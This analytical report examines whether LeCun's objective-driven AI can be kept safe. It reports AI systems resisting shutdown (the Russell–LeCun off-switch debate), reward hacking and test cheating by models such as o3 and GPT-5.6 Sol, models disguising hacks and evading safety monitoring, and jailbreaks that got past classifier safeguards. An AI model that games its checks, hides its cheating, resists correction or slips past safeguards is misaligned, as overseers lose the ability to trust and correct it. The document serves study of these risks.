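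Much of the failure in the two-room task came from an ordinary data error. The agent moved twice as far in the video frames as in the recorded positions, and the model learned both speeds. Its validation error looked normal, so a standard test would not have revealed the fault. After the researchers corrected the positions and trained the model further, the planner went on to lose 5% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%. A defender of LeCun's design can fairly call this a bug that engineers found and fixed, but they found it by carrying out bad plans in a simulator, which is not an option for a plan that might kill somebody.

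These experiments show that optimisation can push a learned model into error, and a safety guardrail that relies on the same model's predictions would have the same error. They don't show how often a guardrail would fail, because none of them included one and they measured whether plans reached their goals.

The problem also appears with learned objectives. Tian and colleagues give an example from work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton on reward models, which are networks that learn to score behaviour. In that example, training against the learned score overoptimises a stand-in for the real goal. Long plans are vulnerable too. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes earlier work on a two-level version of LeCun's kind of model, in which the planner exploited the upper level's predictions.

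*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* (Vendrov, 2022) counts inspection among the design's main advantages. It argues that because the system plans explicitly, people could look at the predicted states and reject any plan that contains a catastrophe. Inspection would catch plans whose harm the model predicts correctly, but not the failures that Tian and colleagues found, where the predicted outcome looked realistic. In the two-room task, the predicted endings of all but one of the failed plans were as close to the training data as real frames were. Several standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did little better than chance at separating those plans from good ones.

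Researchers have several partial remedies. Agrawal and colleagues trained the world model on small changes to its inputs, chosen to make its predictions as wrong as possible. The faster planner then matched or beat the slower one in a tenth of the time. Tian and colleagues added a second network that infers actions from the predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the inferred ones. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76%.

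Replanning helps as well. When the agent in that task could make a second plan after seeing where the first had taken it, its success rate was 88% even without the extra network, though that test also stopped each search after 10 rounds. LeCun's system would replan constantly, so this is a good reply to many of the failures. But replanning only helps when the first mistake can be corrected, as when a robot drops a cube, and not when it hits a pedestrian.

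Some mathematical guarantees exist. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much worse the system's chosen plan can be, on average, than the best plan. For a plan of *T* steps, the limit has the form

2 × *T* × *c* × √*R*

where *R* is the world model's prediction risk for the worst action and *c* is a constant. A plan ten times as long therefore needs a hundredth of the risk to keep the same limit. The theorem is useful, but it concerns average performance, and a safety guarantee has to cover rare disasters. It also needs good predictions for every action, including the ones that are missing from the training data.

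### Making a limit that the planner cannot trade away

A hard constraint would satisfy the third premise, but a penalty can do so only if what the system could gain by breaking the rule has a known limit. If that gain can never exceed 100, and the smallest violation counts as 0.01, any penalty weight above 10,000 is enough. No finite weight is enough if the possible gain is unlimited.

LeCun's February 2026 post describes the guardrails as constraints, which suggests the stricter version. But the post also says the system must fulfil its goal, and a robot delivering medicine to a ward whose only entrance is full of people can't both complete the delivery and obey the guardrail. The guardrail holds only if the robot can give up on the delivery.

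Uncertainty makes an absolute safety rule difficult to follow. Almost any movement near people carries some risk, so a robot that accepted none would stand still. Engineers can instead set a maximum probability, such as one violation in a million trips. A fleet that makes a million trips a day could then cause a violation every day while staying within the limit. Engineers still have to trade safety against usefulness when they choose that limit.

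When control engineers know how a machine moves, they can enforce narrow limits on it by placing a filter between the planner and the motors. Let *h* be a robot's distance from a fixed obstacle, minus one metre, and suppose the filter only permits actions that leave *h* at least half as large as before. A robot three metres away has an *h* of 2, so it may move to two metres from the obstacle, then to 1.5 metres, then to 1.25. However long it continues, it never comes within one metre of the obstacle, whatever actions the planner proposes. A function used in this way is called a control barrier function.

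The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot always has a permitted action, which is false if it is moving too fast to brake. The second is that the engineers know the largest possible error in the robot's measurements and predictions, so that they can add a safety margin. If the distance might be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, they can keep the robot 10 centimetres further away. A learned world model usually comes with only an average error, which is not enough to set that margin.

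Engineers can also formally verify the filter, meaning they prove mathematically that its code obeys the rule under the stated assumptions. They therefore have a workable way to satisfy the third premise for distances, speeds, temperatures and other measurable quantities, and a partial way to satisfy the second where they can put a firm limit on prediction error. But a proof about *h* helps only if *h* is well chosen, and nobody knows what function to use for empathy.

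### Fixed guardrails in a system that learns

LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to stay the same while most of the system around it learns. Vendrov thinks the configurator is especially important because it modulates the cost, and so is the only way people can change what motivates the system. In his paper, LeCun says little about how the configurator would learn to do this. He suggests keeping its influence simple, perhaps limited to the weights of a few built-in drives, which would make the system easier to predict.

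The training method could weaken the guardrails. If engineers trained the configurator to reduce the total cost, it could succeed by lowering the weight on any guardrail that added heavily to the total. To prevent this, they would need to judge it by some other measure or give it no control over safety terms. The second option is simple and probably right, though LeCun would then need to say which drives count as safety terms.

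The critic raises a different difficulty, because the system relies on it to estimate the distant consequences of a plan. Byrnes points out that the critic learns from past experience but has to evaluate plans that may be unlike anything the system has tried. An unusual plan could therefore look attractive because the critic underestimates its cost, even though the intrinsic cost has not changed.

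A guardrail can stay the same while the meaning of its input changes. Suppose it uses a number in the world model's representation that stands for the distance to the nearest person. If further training changes the representation, that number may stand for something else. Byrnes raised this problem in the comments on his essay and said he was confused about how a fixed cost function could work with representations that keep changing.

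One solution is to stop the perception module from learning. Agrawal and colleagues did this in their experiments, where a fixed encoder turned images into representations and only the predictor learned. A commenter on Byrnes's essay proposed a looser version, letting the upper levels of the world model change slowly enough for the guardrails and the people overseeing them to keep up. He thought those levels might have to stay much the same for five years at a time. That could preserve what the guardrails mean, but few companies would want to sell a system whose understanding of the world was so out of date.

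Vendrov also doubts that the modules will stay separate. If engineers train the whole system together, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policies for acting. People who inspected the official plan would then miss part of what drives the system's behaviour. Byrnes is more optimistic and thinks designers can probably keep the world model to its intended job.

### The robot and the off switch

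LeCun and Russell argued about several of these premises in 2019, three years before LeCun published his design. In Russell's example, a robot is sent to fetch coffee. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for succeeding, and there is a probability *p* that somebody switches it off on the way. If the robot does nothing, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses a button that disables the person, its expected reward is 1. So it does best by pressing the button whenever *p* is greater than zero.

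LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. This is true of a single errand, but not of a standing instruction to keep the coffee pot full. Even on a single errand, the danger is that the robot will protect itself before it delivers the coffee.

LeCun's main answer was that designers would add a safeguard term. If pressing the button carries a penalty of *c*, the expected reward for pressing it is 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the button alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*, the probability that it will otherwise be switched off. A penalty of 1 deters the robot unless it is certain to be switched off, and a slightly larger penalty deters it even then. LeCun is therefore right that a simple term solves the problem as Russell stated it.

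But the robot might also lock the kitchen door or take a route where nobody can reach it. Each of these needs its own safeguard, or a general term that covers all of them. In the same exchange, Richard Mallah argued that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly. LeCun answered that a competent designer would include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appeared. He cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

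Russell thought the Facebook example proved his own point, because the platform reached billions of people and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. He was glad they could reset it, but he assumed the platform was still optimising some fixed objective, inside a company that was maximising profit. When LeCun said that existential threats had to be "explicitly designed as such", Russell answered that nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to threaten humanity, yet they had foreseen global warming decades earlier and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them.

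LeCun conceded that people can't predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that objectives must be updatable and that people should be able to train minor parts of them through simple interaction. He doubted that anybody would accidentally build a powerful machine with a bad objective they could not change. The fixed intrinsic cost in his 2022 paper makes that doubt harder to accept, since engineers would have to make corrections between versions or through the trainable critic. Either way, the machine would need a reason not to resist correction, because a new safeguard may make it worse at achieving its current objective.

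Russell's alternative is a machine that is uncertain about what people want, which would give it a reason to leave its off switch working. Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that an errand is worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance that it does harm worth −2. If the robot goes ahead regardless, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it lets the owner stop it, and the owner stops only the harmful errand, the expected value is 0.8. This benefit depends on the owner judging correctly, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain that the errand is good. A robot with LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost would have no such uncertainty about what to minimise.

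Zador, who took LeCun's side, thought Russell's solution was possible but unnatural, because a robot that attacked people would risk retaliation and so would have better options in most realistic settings. Russell's example shows that resistance can be optimal, but not how often it would be. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout, later said that both sides should have debated how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy, given what we believe about the machine's objective.

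LeCun also proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set other systems' objectives. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a system trained against a fixed judge does not produce the right results. The experiments on world models support his caution. A second learned network can catch errors the first one misses, but it also gives the planner new errors to exploit.

### Whether people would build the limited system

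LeCun's best argument for the fifth premise is that safety and usefulness both depend on predicting what an action will do. A robot needs those predictions to complete a task, and its guardrails need them to prevent harm, so better world models should improve both. The extra network that Tian and colleagues tested added at most 3.1% to planning time and made several planners much more successful.

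However, the check did not significantly improve performance on tasks where the planner had rarely gone wrong, and it sometimes seemed to make performance worse. In one test, which involved pushing an object into place, success fell from 67% to 52%. The researchers recommend not adding the check to such planners. A company can leave out a check that is only meant to improve performance, but a safety guardrail has to stay on even when it lowers performance.

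Vendrov expects safety to cost more as systems become more capable. He cites a rule of thumb from computer engineering that each extra nine of reliability multiplies the cost by ten, so going from 99% to 99.999% would cost 1,000 times as much. He thinks AI might be worse. Customers would also have alternatives to LeCun's architecture. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports, citing Wired, that LeCun says LLMs are becoming really good at generating code, so a business that needs a programming agent can buy one now.

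The fields AMI Labs has chosen are more favourable to him. The owner of a chemical plant may pay for a controller that stays within proven temperature limits, and won't mind that it never tries anything surprising. Avoiding the unfamiliar is a bigger drawback in scientific research. Byrnes considers a penalty that keeps an AI system close to situations it already knows, which would reduce the risk that it exploits errors in its critic. He thinks this may be the start of a good idea, but that the obvious versions would cripple the system's ability to learn new things and make discoveries.

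## Systems that satisfy their stated objective in unintended ways

People were writing objectives for machines to optimise long before LLMs existed, so there is plenty of evidence about how well people specify what they want. Much of this evidence concerns specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in reinforcement learning, and many now use that term for any cheating by a model.

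Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). An agent had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

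Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, keeps a list of such cases. She introduced it in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, where she limited it to clear hacks and left out solutions that were merely poor. The list had about 60 entries when *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) was published.

Commercial products have the same problem. A harmless example from ChatGPT appears in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a grave danger. OpenAI had built a scoring model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then kept mentioning them.

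### What counts as specification gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The evaluation function is whatever rule or program produces the score.

CoastRunners counted the points correctly and the learning algorithm worked correctly, so there was no faulty code to fix. But a bug can also make gaming possible. One simulated robot was supposed to learn to walk, but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which worked only because of an error in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem was the designers' assumption that the simulated physics was right. Designers of a real traffic system could make a similar mistake by assuming that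 its software has no security holes.

A jailbreak needs somebody who wants the model to break its rules. Nobody wanted the boat to go in circles.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective. Researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the end of the level anyway. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, so this behaviour scored badly, whereas the boat's behaviour scored very well.

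Some cases are harder to classify. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. Nobody had intended that particular move, but it was not gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win. In another case, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. Both solutions were surprising and scored well, so telling them apart depends on knowing what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to separate the two kinds of case.

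Rogero counts as reward hacking a medical example that I would place on the border with learning the wrong goal.

 

Researchers trained networks to recognise pneumonia in chest scans, but the networks learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. They scored well on scans from those hospitals and much worse on unfamiliar ones, so whether they satisfied their stated objective in an unintended way depends on which scans are used as the test.

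In a third case, METR, which measures what AI models can do, found a model trying to read the answers to programming problems from its files, although the files contained none. METR counted this as reward hacking, but under the two-part definition it was only an attempt, because it could not have raised the score.

### Reward hacking by language models

That case comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), which focuses on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR tested o3 on programming and AI research tasks. To find cheating, its staff read runs with unusually high scores and manually checked runs that another model had flagged as suspicious.

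On HCAST, a large set of software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, but those tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

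Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no concept of a race's purpose, models like o3 can describe what their users want. METR tested whether this ability keeps them from cheating. After o3 had planned to cheat on one task, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no in all 10 trials.

METR also changed the instructions on one task and ran each version 20 times. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs. It did so in 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. These differences amount to two or three runs and could be chance, but none of the instructions came close to eliminating the cheating. METR still considered the cheating fairly benign, because o3 openly described what it was doing and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious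 ways.

A year later, cheating spoiled one of METR's own measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

METR normally counts the cheating runs as failures, which gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Excluding them gives 71 hours, but this leaves several of the most informative long tasks without data, and the interval is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to approve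 the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

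AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and capability, and thinks how developers train a model matters a good deal. That is mildly encouraging, since developers can change their training. But AISI also warns that the same rate of cheating could do more harm in a more capable model. Rogero places the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test, at the far end of the same progression.

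### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* examined whether cheating in training affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual chats would have thought the problem was gone.

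Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following instructions, so the training does not reward disobedience. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works and that it has known gaps.

In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, which they chose because they were hackable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests without a clear grader. Given the choice of environments, the result shows what such training can produce, not how Anthropic's products normally behave.

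### Whether countermeasures work

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight tests, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service model can choose not to send an angry customer the link for rating its work. In another, a model has to complete several written tasks, but the file for one of them is empty, and the model can either report this or invent an answer. Every leading model they tested gamed most of the eight tests, Grok 4 most often and the Claude models least.

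The researchers then told models what to do if a task was impossible. In the test with the empty file, this cut gaming to below 3% for every model except Grok, which fell to 7%. It worked less well in the programming tests. They also forbade the specific exploit available in each test. This nearly eliminated gaming in a test about recording sales but had a smaller effect in the programming tests.

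*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* gives the most encouraging result.

In this 2026 study, eight models received a policy against cheating and a channel for reporting faulty tasks. The share of runs with reward hacking fell from 23.6% to 5.3%. Six models stopped entirely, and the remaining cases all came from the other two, both Gemini models. Cases of tampering fell from 35 to 15, while other kinds of hacking fell from 50 to 4.

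Instructions alone are often much less effective. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and every model it tested took some of them. Kimi K2.5 cheated least often, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 most often, at 76.1%. A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on programming tasks under instructions that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it, and the models often disguised it in their written reasoning.

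*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's internal activations reduced reward hacking, and that adjustments derived from programming tasks also worked on tasks in ordinary language. Including a list of principles in the prompt also worked well, though the researchers expect prompts to become less effective over long tasks.

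Some newer models also cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation, reports the lowest cheating rates for Claude Mythos Preview among the models compared on impossible programming problems, at 37.5% in one condition and 20% in another. Those rates are still high, and they are not directly comparable with AISI's 7.8% for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling rates from different tests because they depend on the task, the supporting software and the rule for deciding what counts as cheating.

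A falling rate may also mean that models have learned to hide their cheating. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards any cheating the monitor misses. It recommends closing the loophole in the scoring program instead. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said it was reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's overt misbehaviour, and that it could become more concerned if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models.

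### Why the problem carries over to objective-driven AI

LeCun can accept every recorded jailbreak without changing his position, because he already considers LLMs uncontrollable. Specification gaming is harder for him to dismiss, because it also occurs in systems without a language model, such as the boat and the Lego arm. In both cases the designers stated an objective, and an optimisation process found behaviour that scored well on it but was not what they wanted. Krakovna's list also includes evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by repeated selection. Objective-driven AI would also search for behaviour that does well on a stated objective.

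Suppose LeCun's planner played CoastRunners with a perfect world model, and its designers used the game's score as its objective. If finishing the race earns 100 points and circling earns 120, the planner predicts both results correctly and chooses to circle, which it could do in its first race. Better predictions help when a planner is exploiting an error in its world model, but here the predictions are already right, and an accurate world model only helps the planner find ways to score points without racing. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that stating the objective correctly matters more as the algorithms improve.

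*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* calls a stated objective unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises its expected value can never lower the expected value of what people really want. The paper proves that if a system can choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, the stated objective is unhackable only when the two rank all behaviours identically or when one of them gives every behaviour the same score.

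A stated objective can therefore rank the outcomes correctly and still lead a system to the wrong choice. Suppose a delivery robot's parcel can arrive broken, late or on time. The owner values these outcomes at 0, 9 and 10, but the stated objective values them at 0, 1 and 10. A slow route is certain to be late, and a risky route has an even chance of breaking the parcel or delivering it on time. Under the stated objective, the risky route has an expected value of 5 and the slow route 1, so the robot takes the risky route. The owner would prefer the slow route, which is worth 9 to them, compared with 5 for the risky one. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common or serious.

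In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna called the evidence for specification gaming strong but saw no convincing evidence that language models pursue goals. That doubt would weaken the argument about LLMs but not about LeCun's system, which would pursue goals by design.

An AI system may understand what people meant and still not do it. In METR's test, o3 understood well enough but cheated anyway. A planner that minimises a fixed cost function would likewise follow its designers' intentions only as far as that function expresses them.

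### How much separate guardrails and planning would help

Unlike the systems in these experiments, LeCun's design keeps its guardrails separate from the task objective and chooses actions by planning, without first learning habits through reward.

A planner with a fixed cost function has the advantage of not being trained by reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and gaming rose by 32% to 170%. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a larger difference on another test, where DeepSeek-V3 cheated 0.6% of the time and a version trained by reinforcement learning cheated 13.9% of the time. Anthropic's most worrying result, that cheating spreads into sabotage, also came from training. The planner wouldn't pick up a general habit of cheating in this way, although LeCun's optional fast mode, which imitates earlier plans, could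 copy the bad ones.

But gaming does not require training by reward. The pneumonia networks learned from labelled examples, and the models in the four pairs already gamed some tests before reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found gaming in simple simulated worlds without training on those tasks, and concluded that it is a structural consequence of capable models optimising imperfect objectives. That conclusion is a little too strong for the evidence, since leading models have usually had reinforcement learning on other tasks. The boat-race planner is a clearer case because it needs no reward training.

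Guardrails would help by preventing harm, but the boat might still not finish the race. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 30 points for catching fire and hitting other boats. Circling is now worth 90 points, less than finishing the race, so the boat finishes. If it then finds a way to circle without fires or collisions, it goes back to circling for 120 points.

A boat circling harmlessly in a lagoon is a considerable success for LeCun's claim about control, because it stays within its limits and people can stop it. Its owner can notice the problem and write a better objective. An inspector might see the circles in the predicted states before the race starts. Expert work would be harder to inspect, because METR found that telling a clever solution from a cheat can take specialised knowledge and a careful reading of the code.

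The argument then depends on whether a planner can game the guardrails too, since they are also stated objectives and depend on the system's estimate of the world. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. Similarly, if a guardrail penalised a robot for each person its cameras detected nearby, the robot could lower the penalty by looking away. A world model that kept track of people out of sight would prevent this. Making the guardrail's code immutable would not, because the robot can change what the guardrail measures without touching the code.

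Designers can enforce simple limits, such as a maximum speed, with separate sensors and a hard constraint. For broader guardrails, they would have to anticipate the loopholes, which the experiments with prompts suggest is difficult. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could forbid the exact exploit in each test because they had built the tests. They expect weaker results in real use, where developers would not know every exploit in advance.

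## Jailbreaks and the limits of safeguards added by training

Developers who try to prevent jailbreaks also have to anticipate loopholes, while opponents actively look for them. A jailbreak is both misuse by the person who attempts it and a failure of control, because the model doesn't stay within the limits that the operating company set.

### Why trained refusals give no guarantee

Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This leaves the long tail of uncovered prompts that LeCun complains about. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still vastly outnumber the examples in any training set. Developers rely on the model to generalise as they hoped to prompts outside that set, and nobody can yet inspect a large network and prove that it will.

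Testing has the same limitation. If a model refuses all 10,000 harmful requests in a test, testers can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only if later requests resemble those in the test. Ordinary users' requests may, but attackers look for requests the testers didn't think of.

A rare error becomes likely over enough attempts, just as it does when a planner searches many plans. If a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in 100,000, someone who submits 100,000 different requests has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from each refusal, so they need fewer attempts. They can also reuse and share a prompt that works. That prompt may succeed nearly every time, even though the model's average failure rate is still one in 100,000.

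The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, notes that models sometimes answer a malicious request without a jailbreak, even in a category where they refuse other requests.

### The layers around the model

Developers therefore add other safeguards around the trained model. Anthropic has described these in unusual detail for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and this restriction is also a safeguard.

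Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers that provide much of the model's protection. These are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic also trains the model to refuse and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It keeps customer data for 30 days so its staff can investigate attacks.

The cybersecurity classifiers sort requests into four categories, which Anthropic published after the launch. Prohibited uses include writing ransomware. High-risk dual uses, such as developing working exploits, are work that both security professionals and criminals do. Low-risk dual uses include scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses include debugging. Anthropic wants to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. It also blocks a large share of the low-risk requests, and some benign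 ones, as a safety margin.

Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier that catches nearly all of them can still block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, it catches 99 of them and also blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. To catch the remaining harmful request, the developer would probably have to block even more harmless ones.

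Combining layers can help a great deal. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if every layer misses the same attacks, 10% still get through. Trained refusals and classifiers may share weaknesses, since both come from neural networks that learned from examples. A company that also monitors accounts can suspend an attacker's account after noticing the misuse, whatever trick the attacker used, though by then the attacker may already have the answer.

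None of these layers makes the model controllable by design. Refusal is a tendency the model learns in training, and the other layers are restrictions the company imposes from outside the model.

### What evaluators have found

AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to obtain answers that break a company's own rules. In every system they have tested, they have found a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of malicious requests. The resulting answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

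Some systems have become harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons and other biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

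These are only two systems, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. According to AISI, users can then cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer can't repair their copy afterwards.

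AISI found almost no relationship between models' capability and their resistance to attack. Differences in scores on a standard capability test accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks from a public competition (*R*² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences. Companies willing to spend money on safeguards can therefore improve them, but safeguards won't improve automatically as models become more capable.

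Fable 5 may have ended AISI's run of successes. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none as of 30 June.

Those hours are not directly comparable with AISI's seven, because AISI measured how long an expert took to succeed, while Anthropic added up the time many people spent without succeeding. Anthropic also had a stake in the result. Even so, thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak would be a large improvement, though Anthropic thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

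### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak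 was minor but acknowledged having few details.

US officials were also angry that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set up a new body to review such models, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which relies on reporting by Axios. One official also accused the company of knowing that a jailbreak could occur. The Decoder replied that anyone who works closely with these models knows this, and that nobody could supply an "unhackable" model if the government insisted on one. But it also recalled that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death". Given that warning, the company could hardly be surprised that officials took a jailbreak seriously.

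Anthropic suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It warned that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases from the leading companies would essentially stop.

More than 100 security experts and technology executives asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could also find software flaws, and that the order took good tools away from defenders. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*, Mozilla, for instance, had used an earlier Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, which it then fixed. In the same article, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, calls the restriction a "very blunt instrument". LeCun also opposed it, comparing it to banning the printing press (Kitson,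 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*).

The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. It had not made Fable 5 impossible to jailbreak, and wrote that this was probably impossible for any AI model. US government researchers tested the safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have wanted more at first, but they accepted this fix, along with promises of earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks.

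Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its four criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic's draft illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would receive a severe rating. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, but it doesn't measure control, because the model violates its limits to the same degree in both cases.

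### Rising costs and persistent failures

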